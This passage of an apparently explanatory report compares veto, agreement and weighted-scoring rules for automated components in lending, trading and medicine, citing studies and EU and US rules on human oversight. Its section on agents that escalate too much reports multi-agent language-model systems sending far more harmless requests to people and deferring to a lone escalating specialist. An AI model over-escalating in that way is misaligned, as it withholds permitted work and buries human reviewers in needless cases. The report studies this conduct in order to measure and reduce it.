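Repeating only the checks that use the changed value would take less work, but the designer would then need a complete list of what each control reads. Besanson recommends repeating every check when that list is incomplete or can change. A language model that reads the whole application may use any value in it, so its verdict should probably expire after any repair.

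The procedure also assumes that nothing relevant changes between the last check and the action. Two orders of 60 can both pass against a remaining budget of 100 if both checks finish before either order goes out. It further assumes that a control always gives the same answer to the same input, which a language model may not do. Suppose a component misses 10% of bad proposals, with independent errors on each attempt. An agent that can submit the same bad proposal up to five times will get it through about 41% of the time. Resubmissions therefore need a limit, as retries of an unfinished check do, and each one should address the objection.

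### The order and source of repairs

When two components can both repair a proposal, the result may depend on which goes first. In a second version of Besanson's simulation, the budget control can cut an order's quantity until the order fits. Consider an order for ten units with a recorded cost of 5 each, a true cost of 10 each and a budget of 60. If the evidence control goes first, it corrects the cost, which raises the order's value to 100. The budget control then cuts the order to five units, worth 50, to satisfy both the budget and a separate limit on carbon emissions. If the budget control goes first, it makes no cut because the order's recorded value is only 50. The evidence control then corrects the cost, which raises the value to 100 and puts the order over budget.

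Besanson tried both sequences of repairs on 243 combinations of quantities, costs and budgets, and the results differed for 86. They also differed for 150 of 200 randomly chosen combinations. A final round of checks would stop the over-budget order in the example, but it would leave the business with a blocked order instead of a smaller one it could place. The written policy should therefore specify the sequence. With three or more repairs, one may undo another and start a loop, a problem Besanson does not resolve.

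Repairs can spread errors as well as correct them. Besanson's evidence control takes its trusted costs from records it accepted earlier, and some of those contain plausible errors that it cannot detect. When orders went out daily, an average of 14.7 repairs per run used a bad value from these records. Trusting a value only after three consistent records in a row reduced the average to 0.2, and using the median of the last three records reduced it to 1.8. A lender that corrects an applicant's stated income from an old loan file faces the same risk, and rechecking won't help if every component relies on the old file.

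### How many people the reviews need

If a person reviews every proposal that the system does not accept, the number of reviewers needed is

N (1 − T) m / h

where N is the number of proposals per day, T is throughput, m is the minutes per review and h is the minutes that each reviewer can spend on reviews per day. Suppose a review takes 20 minutes and each reviewer has six hours a day for them, so one person can handle 18 cases. For 1,000 proposals a day, the load is:

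| Source of the holds | Held per day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Besanson's simulation, loose budgets | 56 | 3.1 |
| Besanson's simulation, tight budgets | 664 | 36.9 |
| False vetoes, two components at 5% each | 98 | 5.4 |
| False vetoes, six components at 5% each | 265 | 14.7 |

The first two rows scale down Besanson's results, in which the controls held 572 of 10,164 orders with loose budgets and 6,747 with tight ones. The last two rows are based on the assumptions that errors are independent and all loans are sound.

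A small shortage of reviewers creates a large backlog over time. With three reviewers for the 56 daily cases in the top row, the queue grows by about two cases a day, or 500 in a working year. If nobody reviews a held case, the applicant has in practice been refused, but may never receive a formal refusal.

Not every hold needs its own review. With tight budgets, the budget control flagged 6,531 orders. Reading them one by one would waste reviewers' time, because the useful decision is whether to raise the budget. Repairs also reduce the number of orders people must review. With loose budgets, the evidence control flagged 1,011 orders and repaired 439 of them, leaving 572 for people.

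Human review can greatly reduce the harm done by a strict component's false vetoes. In the earlier example of 10,000 loans, the sanctions component caught nine matches and wrongly blocked about 500 sound loans. If staff review all 509, a false veto leads to 20 minutes of work and some delay instead of a lost loan. The reviews take about 170 hours in total, or 19 hours for each match found. That is a reasonable amount of work to avoid lending to a sanctioned person, provided that staff are still reading carefully when they reach the last case.

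### A veto or an agreement rule

The right amount of review depends on how much worse an error is than an unnecessary check. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested this on legal citations. Each of the 5,314 questions contained a passage from a court opinion that cited an earlier case, and a model had to choose what the earlier case decided. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the correct option with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". The six text-generating models still chose one of the wrong options in 38% to 86% of those questions.

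Demir then added a decision model, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Under the veto rule, the system accepts the first model's answer unless the decision model's probability for "none" exceeds a threshold. Under the agreement rule, it accepts an answer only if both models choose it. When the decision model gives a different case the highest probability, the agreement rule therefore sends the disagreement to a person, while the veto does nothing. A designer can make the veto stricter by lowering its threshold, but the agreement rule offers only one trade-off for each pair of models.

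Demir scores each policy as k times the wrong citations plus the unnecessary reviews, where k is how many times worse a wrong citation is. For Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, alone and with Perplexity's pplx-decider, the results on 3,720 test questions give these costs per 100 questions:

| Policy | Wrong citations | Unnecessary reviews | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 18.4% | 3.0% | 21.4 | 95.0 | 187.0 |
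| Both models must agree | 9.4% | 12.7% | 22.1 | 59.7 | 106.7 |

The agreement rule is better than Gemini alone once a wrong citation is about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review. Since a wrong citation can lead to court sanctions and a review takes some of a lawyer's time, almost any law firm would prefer the agreement rule to Gemini alone. The agreement rule may not be the best policy, though. At k = 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the questions to a person and cut wrong citations to about 2% or less. Demir chose these values of k for illustration and knows of no measured value for legal research.

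The 12.7% also understates the queue, because it counts only questions where the correct case was among the options. A lawyer would also have to handle questions that the system rightly flagged because the correct case was missing.

### Agents that escalate too much

Adding specialised components can greatly increase the number of cases that a system sends to people. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) gave eight models 2,400 requests based on reports from fields such as aviation and emergency management. For each request, a model had to comply, refuse or escalate. Over-escalation is the share of requests that the model escalated when it should have complied or refused.

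A single agent over-escalated 3.8% of the time on average. The rate rose to 15.8% when another agent first assessed policy, hidden harm and the need for oversight together, and to 28.3% when three agents assessed these separately and a final agent combined their advice. If 1,000 requests a day need no escalation and each review takes 20 minutes, the increase from 3.8% to 28.3% means that about 16 reviewers are needed instead of two. Average accuracy also fell, from 59.1% to 55.5%.

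Part of the cause was how the final agent treated a lone dissenter. With Mistral-Small-24B, it followed a lone recommendation to escalate 69.8% of the time, but a lone recommendation to comply only 0.2% of the time. The escalating specialist had something close to a veto that nobody had deliberately given it. Other models behaved differently, and Llama-3.2-3B followed a lone recommendation to comply 80.5% of the time. A simple majority vote escalated less for most models.

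All three specialists checked for reasons not to comply, so some increase was likely. Sheshanarayana and Magar ran each setup only once, and most of the models were small or old. But a lender's fraud, sanctions and fair-lending components also check for reasons to refuse, so the same problem could easily arise there.

A formal rule for escalation can also send people a much larger share of questions in some subjects than in others. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three models debate multiple-choice questions and averaged the probabilities they gave each answer. The system keeps every answer whose average probability is above a cut-off. It acts if exactly one answer remains and otherwise sends the question to a person. They set the cut-off separately for each subject, using questions with known answers, so that the remaining answers would include the correct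 one about 95% of the time. The system sent people 1.8% of mathematics questions and 93.8% of law questions.

Across eight subjects, the three models ended the debate with a unanimous wrong answer on 586 questions and a unanimous right one on 3,434. The rule flagged 81.9% of the wrong answers and 31.9% of the right ones, so about three in ten flagged answers were wrong. In law, it flagged 97.5% of the wrong answers and 95.9% of the right ones, so its flags gave a reviewer almost no help in deciding which answers to distrust. In mathematics, it flagged only four of the 35 wrong answers. The 95% target is an average over questions, and the models were accurate enough in mathematics that the rule could meet it while missing most of their errors. Before setting a review budget, a designer should check what share of wrong answers and what share of right answers the rule flags in each kind of case.

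### Nearly binding alerts in hospitals

For decades, hospitals have used software that flags problems with doctors' decisions. A soft stop usually requires only that the doctor acknowledge a warning, while a hard stop blocks the order. As *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* explains, some hard stops let the doctor continue after a significant step, such as consulting a pharmacist.

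Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a randomised trial that they and their colleagues published in 2010. It tested an alert against prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because taking both greatly increases the risk of bleeding. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to the alert or to the usual practice, a warning phone call from a pharmacist. The alert blocked the second drug and stated that the combination was prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians could override it by calling the pharmacy or by recording that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

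The alert changed far more orders than the phone calls did. After 57% of the 194 alerts, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the control group, the same was true of 13.5% of the 148 occasions when the alert would have appeared. The effect declined after the first three months, but the groups still differed at the end.

The hospital's ethics board at first doubted whether it was ethical to deny the control group the alert, but it later stopped the trial early because the alert might cause harm. The alerts had involved 52 patients, and four of them, about one in 13, went for some time without a drug they needed. One received the antibiotic three days late, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it when it was needed to prevent infection. The other two received warfarin one and three days late. The four patients' records showed no infection or clot that the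 delays could have caused.

The researchers did not measure how many bleeds the alert prevented, so it is unclear whether it did more good than harm. But the delays occurred even though clinicians could bypass the alert in two ways, and they used the pneumonia option for only seven alerts. An override helps only if the person who needs it knows about it and has time to use it. In an emergency, granting temporary permission and reviewing the case soon afterwards may be safer than holding the order.

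Later evidence on hard stops is fairly positive. HealthITAnalytics reports on a review in which 11 of the 15 studies that measured the delivery of care found an improvement, and half of those that measured patients' health found a benefit. However, clinicians can satisfy a hard stop without thinking about what they enter. TechTarget's account of the same review describes a mandatory pain assessment that many clinicians completed the fastest way, even when this made the record inaccurate.

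### A flag that asks for a second look

The German PRAIM study tested a non-binding objection in breast-cancer screening. It followed 461,818 women at 12 sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists read each woman's images. If either found something suspicious, a conference of radiologists decided whether to recall her for more tests.

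The AI system first lets the radiologist reach a conclusion without seeing its suspicions. If the radiologist sees nothing suspicious and the AI strongly disagrees, the system marks the area that concerns it and asks for a second look. The radiologist can then accept or reject the suggestion. Among the 260,739 women whose images at least one radiologist read with AI support, the results were:

| Stage | Examinations |
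|---|---|
| AI score high enough for a flag | 3,959 |
| Radiologist saw nothing suspicious, so the flag appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the flag | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for tests | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

One flag in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. The 110 radiologists in the AI group saw about 20 flags each over nearly 20 months, or about one a month, so few could have become used to dismissing them. They spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations that the AI rated highly suspicious, compared with 30 seconds on those it left unlabelled.

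After adjustment, radiologists with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The comparison wasn't randomised, because radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, and some used it mainly for images the AI had already labelled normal. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this, and their result held in several other analyses. The 204 cancers are also 0.8 per 1,000 women, which is close to the estimated difference.

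Radiologists rejected 1,156 flags, and nobody yet knows how many of the women flagged in those cases had cancer. A binding flag would have sent them all to the conference, and some might have had needless tests or treatment. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow up with the women after two to three years. Until then, the study shows that a non-binding flag can do a lot of good, but not that it does better than a binding one.

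The AI's "normal" label was advisory as well. Radiologists recalled 1,905 women despite that label and found 20 cancers among them. If the label had been binding, the other 1,885 women would have avoided a recall, but the screening would have missed those 20 cancers.

While people disagreed, the Philadelphia alert withheld a drug that a patient might need that day, whereas PRAIM's flag added a minute or two to a reading. A lender can often use the PRAIM approach for a doubtful affordability score by asking a loan officer to look again before the loan goes out. The same approach would be a poor choice for sanctions checks, because a busy officer could reject a correct flag and complete an illegal payment within seconds.

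### When overrides turn a veto into advice

A veto is effectively only advice if people override correct objections almost as readily as mistaken ones. For example, if a sanctions component detects 90% of matches, but staff release 90% of held loans without regard to the evidence, only 9% of matches will be stopped.

Clinicians override most drug alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* puts the rate at about 90% to 95%, and *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites a range of 49% to 96% for drug safety alerts. But a high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. In the sanctions example, only nine of 509 objections are correct, so a perfect reviewer would override 98% of them.

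The lender needs to know how many of the overrides were wrong. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-interaction alerts in primary care, 158 of 496 overrides were inappropriate. Inappropriate overrides were much more common for alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys, where *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found only 85 of 289 sampled overrides appropriate. In that study, the 40 prescribers who each triggered more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while the others averaged 70%. The difference could reflect habit, which *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes as a result of repeated false alarms, or the busiest prescribers may have seen more irrelevant alerts.

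Stated reasons are of limited help. In the primary-care study, clinicians chose "other" for 98 overrides but explained only 18 of them. The most common reason, for 43.9% of overrides, was that the clinician would monitor the patient as recommended, which is useful only if someone can check whether the monitoring took place. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that some reasons left the matter to another party, even though other users often cannot see the reasons. In many other reasons, clinicians said that the alert was inaccurate, which the people who maintain the alerts need to know.

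A doctor may override an alert without appearing to, by accepting it, cancelling the order and entering it again later. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* therefore counts an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override. The Philadelphia trial looked only at the first ten minutes, so it would have counted a doctor who reordered the drug after an hour as having heeded the alert. Similarly, a loan officer could withdraw a blocked application and resubmit it without the applicant's middle name.

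For a lender, the most useful records would be:

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Override rate for each component and reviewer | A component that raises too many false alarms, or a reviewer who releases nearly everything |
| Time between opening a case and overriding | Overrides too fast for anyone to have read the evidence |
| Later applications from the same person | Blocked loans that return with small changes |
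| Reason, and any promised follow-up | Promises that nobody kept |
| Later outcome of released loans | Correct objections that staff overrode |

Besanson's system keeps a similar record of repairs. For each decision, it logs every control's result, the values before and after the repair, the sequence of repairs and an identifier for each piece of evidence. An auditor can then tell whether a component accepted the original proposal or the repaired one. The identifiers are useful only while the lender keeps the evidence.

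Checking a random sample of overrides works well when many of them are wrong, as in the clinical studies, but poorly when serious mistakes are rare. Suppose staff wrongly release two of the nine sanctions matches along with the 500 sound loans. A random sample of 50 of those 502 overrides has a 19% chance of including either mistake. The lender will learn more by adding test applications with known matches to the queue and counting how many staff release, as long as it can stop those loans before paying them out. If staff release many of the test cases, more training may help for a while, but cutting the 500 false alarms would address a likely cause of the mistakes.

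## What regulation requires when automated components object

The EU and US rules that bear most directly on automated lending and trading narrow the choice between weighted scoring and unanimous veto without prescribing either. Some require that a particular check be able to block an action on its own. Others require a lender to give reasons for a refusal, which is easier under some ways of combining judgments than others.

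### Two people must confirm an identification

The EU's AI Act contains a rule close to unanimous veto, except that people do the judging. The rule, in the European Commission's online text of *Article 14*, on human oversight, covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a camera feed to a database. An organisation may not act on a match, however high its confidence score, until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

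Suppose each of two reviewers wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and correctly confirms 90% of true ones. If their errors are independent, the organisation acts on 4% of false matches and 81% of true ones. If the second reviewer copies the first, it acts on 20% of false matches, the same as with one reviewer. The Act's safeguards against copying are fairly light. According to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, one reviewer may be the person operating the system, and it can be enough for the system to log their separate checks automatically.

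The wording sets a minimum number of confirmations but does not specify what happens if a third reviewer disagrees. If an organisation showed each match to five reviewers and acted whenever any two confirmed it, it would act on 26% of false matches in this example. This practice might well fail the Act's broader requirement for effective oversight. Naming the two reviewers in advance avoids the problem.

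The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, even though a false match in those settings can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

The rest of Article 14 covers every system that the Act classes as high-risk, a category that carries strict legal duties and includes many systems for assessing credit. The people overseeing such a system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it in a safe state. A lender would therefore have difficulty justifying a veto that employees could not reverse even after finding that a sanctions match was mistaken. Staff still could not lend to someone who really is on the list, because the power to reverse an output does not permit them to break another law.

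### When the AI Act's oversight rules begin

As of December 2026, these oversight duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved their starting date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. According to National Law Review, these uses include credit assessment, and the earlier date was 2 August 2026. High-risk systems under EU product-safety laws have until 2 August 2028. The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards companies need for compliance were late.

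If a lender puts a system into service before the starting date, the duties apply only once the system's design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Replacing weighted scoring with vetoes could plausibly count as a significant change because it alters which applicants receive loans, but a small adjustment to one weight probably would not.

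The amending regulation lists agentic AI among the technology codes for the bodies that assess whether systems comply, but that code sets no rule for combining the judgments of several agents.

### Orders that a trading firm must block

Rules for algorithmic trading come closer to prescribing a veto. Article 15 of the European Commission's Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 requires firms to check every order before it reaches a trading venue. Price collars block orders outside set price limits. Other controls stop orders with an unusually large value or volume, and limit how many messages a firm can send. The article has applied since 3 January 2018, according to Better Regulation's *Article 15 Pre-trade controls on order entry*. The United Kingdom kept the same wording in its own version, *Article 15 Pre-trade controls on order entry*.

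Suppose a firm's price collar is 5% on either side of the last price, and an algorithm tries to buy a few shares at 12% above the last price. The order is well within the limits on value, volume and messages. If each of the four controls scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average would be 0.75, and weighted scoring with a threshold of 0.6 would let the order through. Article 15 requires the firm to block it, because passing the other three controls cannot make up for failing the price collar.

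The law prescribes how the controls work but leaves the firm to choose the limits. A firm could technically comply by setting a maximum order value so high that it never blocked anything. To prevent this, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, asks trading, risk and compliance staff to set the limits together, so that the people who profit from an order do not decide alone what would stop it. This request appears in ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), written after a review found that most firms had such controls but that their quality varied.

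ESMA's guidance makes hard blocks mandatory and strongly recommends soft blocks. A soft block has a lower threshold than a hard block and warns the trader, who can override it, preferably only after a deliberate step such as entering the order again. ESMA does not consider a block hard if the trader or the trading desk can override it. Traders should also not be able to get round a hard block by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones.

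Article 15 also requires a trading system to switch itself off after automatically executing the same strategy a set number of times, and to stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. A comparable rule for a lender's agents would stop an agent that kept resubmitting a rejected loan and require a person to restart it.

Firms that let clients trade through their systems must apply their own controls to the clients' orders, separately from any checks the clients run. An order therefore has to pass both sets of checks, and a client cannot loosen the firm's limits. A firm that buys its software or model from another company remains responsible for complying with the rules.

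### When a firm still wants to submit a blocked order

Article 15 allows a firm to submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The firm's risk management staff must verify the request, and a designated individual must authorise it. The article does not list acceptable reasons, so expected profit could in principle be the reason. Other automated checks cannot override the block, however many of them support the order, but the firm's staff can through this procedure.

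| | Remote biometric identification | Algorithmic trading |
|---|---|---|
| What must happen before the action | Two people confirm the match | The order passes every applicable limit |
| Who chooses the standard | The law sets the number of people | The firm sets the limits |
| Exception | EU or national law may waive the rule for police, border and similar uses | Risk staff verify and a designated person authorises a single trade |
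| Applies from | 2 December 2027 | 3 January 2018 |

The AI Act's oversight duties do not apply to AI trading systems in the same way because, according to ESMA, trading is not currently a high-risk use under the Act. The trading rules do not mention AI specifically, but ESMA expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. The trading rules still cover a system if software chooses the price, timing or quantity of orders, even when a trader approves each one.

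### Reasons for refusing an applicant

Duties to explain decisions matter more in lending, because a refused applicant needs to know what went wrong. In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or explain how to obtain them. Stating that the applicant missed a qualifying score is not enough, so a lender that uses weighted scoring cannot report only a total of 0.49 against a threshold of 0.6.

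The regulation's official commentary treats credit scores and automatic denials separately. If a score caused the refusal, the reasons must come from the factors that the system actually scored. The commentary accepts several ways of choosing among them. One is to compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose a lender uses four components with equal weights:

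| Component | Applicant | Average for those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default risk | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Profit | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Fraud | 0.90 | 0.85 | None |
| Affordability | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

By this method, affordability is the main reason for the refusal and default risk is the second. If the lender had reported the two lowest scores, it would have named profit instead of default risk, even though the applicant's profit score is close to those of people who got loans.

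If a single factor automatically led to the refusal, the lender must disclose that factor. The commentary's examples include a bankruptcy and an applicant who is a minor. A veto makes disclosure easy because the record already identifies the objection. Disclosure is harder when the program stops at the first veto, because an applicant might correct the stated problem, apply again and be refused for something the lender never checked the first time.

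Many lenders combine a score with a judgment about the applicant's file. When they refuse an application, the reasons they give must come from whichever part the applicant failed. If the score falls in a middle band and the lender refuses the application after a further assessment, the reasons must come from both parts.

In either case, the name of a component is too vague to serve as a reason. An applicant cannot learn what to change from "affordability", but can from "income too low for the payments requested". Each component therefore has to record the facts behind its score. A language model's record must describe what actually affected the decision, which a plausible explanation written afterwards may not do.

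### What each combining rule can report

For the lender, the rules lead to different explanations and different records:

| Rule | What the applicant can learn | What a supervisor needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted scoring | The factors that lowered the total most | Scores, weights, threshold and any outweighed objections |
| Unanimous veto | The fact behind each objection | Each objection, its evidence and any missing answers |
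| Hard limits followed by scoring | The failed limit, or the main scored factors if every limit was met | The limits, the scores and the stage at which the loan failed |
| Intermediate rule from the Santander study | Possibly a comparison with other applicants | Every competing loan's scores, the settings and the resolved objections |

The intermediate rule is the most awkward to explain. It can refuse a sound loan because another applicant's loan dominated it. The refused applicant may have nothing to correct, and the same application might have succeeded a day earlier. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz expect rules of this kind to produce reasons suitable for refusal notices. That is plausible for checkable objections, but much less plausible for comparisons with other applicants' loans.

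Duties to explain refusals also do little to expose loans that a lender should not have granted. When weighted scoring approves a loan despite a sanctions score of 0.1, the lender has no refusal to explain. A supervisor can find the low score only if the lender logged it.

### An experiment on enforcing rules outside the model

A logged reason is useful to a reviewer only if it is informative. In *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), also of Santander's AI laboratory, tested whether rules in software produce better records than a written policy that a language model interprets. They created 300 synthetic banking cases, divided equally among credit approval, fraud alerts, sanctions screening, money-laundering review and concentration risk. Llama 3.1 70B could approve a case, approve it with conditions, escalate it, defer it or decline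 it.

Under the text-only system, the model received the policy as an instruction. Under mechanical enforcement, ordinary software applied fixed gates. For example, it declined any case with a sanctions flag and a risk score above 0.9, and deferred most cases whose files were less than 15% complete. Other software rejected explanations that were too short or repetitive, prepared three candidate decisions before the model chose one, and kept a random seed hidden until scoring ended.

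The researchers used five measures of governance as well as accuracy:

| Measure | Text-only | Mechanical |
|---|---|---|
| Deferrals with too little information | 27.3% | 7.4% |
| Average information in deferrals, from 0 to 1 | 0.298 | 0.766 |
| Decisions that changed when the same facts were presented differently | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| Degraded files that the system newly deferred or escalated | 35.0% | 55.0% |
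| Sensitivity to the random seed, lower is better | 0.057 | 0.070 |
| Accuracy | 42.2% | 90.9% |

The deferrals improved because of the gates. The gates' messages follow a template that states the missing requirement, such as a completeness of 0.112 against a minimum of 0.15, and the researchers gave every such message a perfect score. Under mechanical enforcement, about 41% of the deferrals that the model wrote still contained too little information, compared with 7.4% of all deferrals. This implies that the gates produced roughly four in five deferrals.

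The text-only figure is also uncertain, because the model rarely deferred. Its reported value and margin of error match three poor deferrals out of 11. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between 27.3% and 7.4% was not statistically significant (p = 0.162). The difference in average information was significant, but it includes the perfect scores given to the templates.

The gain in accuracy is harder to explain. The gates decided 32.7% of cases. Even if they were always right, the model must have been right on at least 86% of the remaining cases, whereas the text-only system was right on at most 63% of those same cases. So either the other software helped, or the two setups differed in some other way that made the correct answer easier to reach. The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time but did not report accuracy for those versions. They also assigned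 the correct answers using rules based on risk, flags and completeness. The gates use the same information, so this favours a system with gates.

The gates run in a fixed order and the first match decides, so a riskier case can get a milder response. A case with a risk score of 0.88 and three flags, one of them for money laundering, goes to a person. A smaller transaction with a risk score of 0.75 and only the money-laundering flag is declined outright. Besanson's rule, under which the strictest response applies, would avoid this.

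The experiment supports moving clear-cut checks into software, as a lender would to enforce a sanctions veto. It does not compare a veto with weighted scoring, because neither system combined the scores of several independent components.

### Removing the option to defer

De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González tested whether deferral helps a system reveal problems by reducing the completeness of 60 files to 10%. They then counted the files the system newly flagged, meaning those it deferred or escalated after the reduction but not before. With mechanical enforcement, the system newly flagged 55% of the files. Without the option to defer, the rate fell to 50%.

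That is a difference of three files. Removing the check on explanations reduced the count by two, so the result is weak evidence that deferral has a special role. The system could also still escalate files, which counted as flagging them. A file the system had already deferred or escalated before the change could not count as newly flagged, so the measure probably understates how often reviewers would have heard about a problem.

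The stronger argument for keeping a deferral option is that accuracy fell when files were incomplete. When the researchers removed information from all the cases, accuracy under mechanical enforcement fell to 38.8%, while the average information in its deferrals rose to 0.852. They conclude that good governance can survive poor task performance. But more missing information sends more cases to the gates, whose templates always score perfectly, so the rise was partly a result of the system's design. The fall in accuracy may also be overstated. The correct answers came from the original files, so the system could be marked wrong for deferring a case that no careful reviewer would have decided with half the information gone.

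### The Santander proposals for finance

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz propose that banks treat legal and risk limits as fixed, so that no score can outweigh them. Within those limits, components could trade off other aims, such as profit and default risk, under a rule whose settings the bank adjusts as the economy changes. The bank would log every assessment, decision and version of the rule. Designated people would have to approve significant changes, and the bank could return to an earlier version if a new one performed badly.

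This arrangement applies hard limits first and scoring second, with a procedure for changing the scoring. It fits the legal provisions fairly well. A trading firm could treat its price collar as fixed while its algorithms weigh cost against speed. A lender could keep its list of automatic denials separate from its scores, as the commentary on Regulation B does.

Fair lending is harder to enforce with a veto alone. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz treat it as a fixed limit, but software can test a limit only if someone can state when a loan breaks it. A rule against using an applicant's religion can be tested on each file, but a difference in refusal rates between two groups appears only across many decisions, so the bank would need regular statistical checks as well as a veto.

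Human approval of "significant" changes also leaves a gap, because many insignificant changes to a threshold can add up to a significant one. ESMA warns about this in trading systems, and considers it good practice to think about retesting whenever a firm changes its risk controls or retrains a model. The Commission's trading rules require someone designated by senior management to review each material change beforehand. A bank that let components revise their own rule could compare each new version with the last one that people approved, not just the previous one.

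The evidence for the proposals is limited. The Santander experiment involved no loans, customers, supervisors or human approvers. The researchers checked the fixed conditions by inspection and did not formally prove that later changes would preserve them. They say the study is not enough for regulatory validation, and recommend starting with non-critical uses and involving regulators early.

The later Santander paper adds little on this point. In its preliminary figures, the fixed conditions rejected half of the proposed changes, and no adopted change broke them. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González say a proper study needs at least 50 rounds of changes per random seed. Even such a study would show only whether the changes respected the fixed conditions, not whether borrowers were better off.

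### When blocking causes the harm

Regulators have good reason to require some blocks, but a block can also increase risk. Suppose a trading firm with a maximum order size of 10,000 shares buys 20,000 by mistake. A single order to sell them all would reduce the firm's exposure, but the volume control would block it. The firm must then use the procedure for blocked orders while the price may be moving against it. If the people who can verify and authorise the trade are hard to reach, the delay could cost more than the original mistake.

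Blocks can affect other traders too. Market makers commit to offering prices at which others can buy and sell. ESMA expects their quotes to pass the pre-trade controls, but EU law requires them to have systems that can meet their commitments at all times. A badly set limit that removed their quotes during a sharp price movement would make trading harder when others most needed it. The Commission's rules therefore require firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading.

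The same rules require firms to review their surveillance for market manipulation every year, including how well it limits false alarms and missed cases. Article 15 has no equivalent provision for orders blocked by mistake. Firms would be wise to measure these mistakes anyway, since a count of blocked orders does not show how many should have been blocked.

The Philadelphia alert delayed treatment for four patients even though doctors could override it. A mistaken veto of a credit application can make the applicant lose a home purchase or turn to a more expensive lender. A refusal notice helps the applicant challenge the mistake if it gives the real reason, but it arrives only after the refusal.

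Under unanimous veto, the lender's fair-lending component can block a loan but not a refusal, although applicants who suffer discrimination have often been refused a loan. Giving the component more power to stop loans would not help those applicants. The lender would need to send proposed refusals through the fair-lending check as well, and hold any refusal the component objects to until a person has reviewed it.
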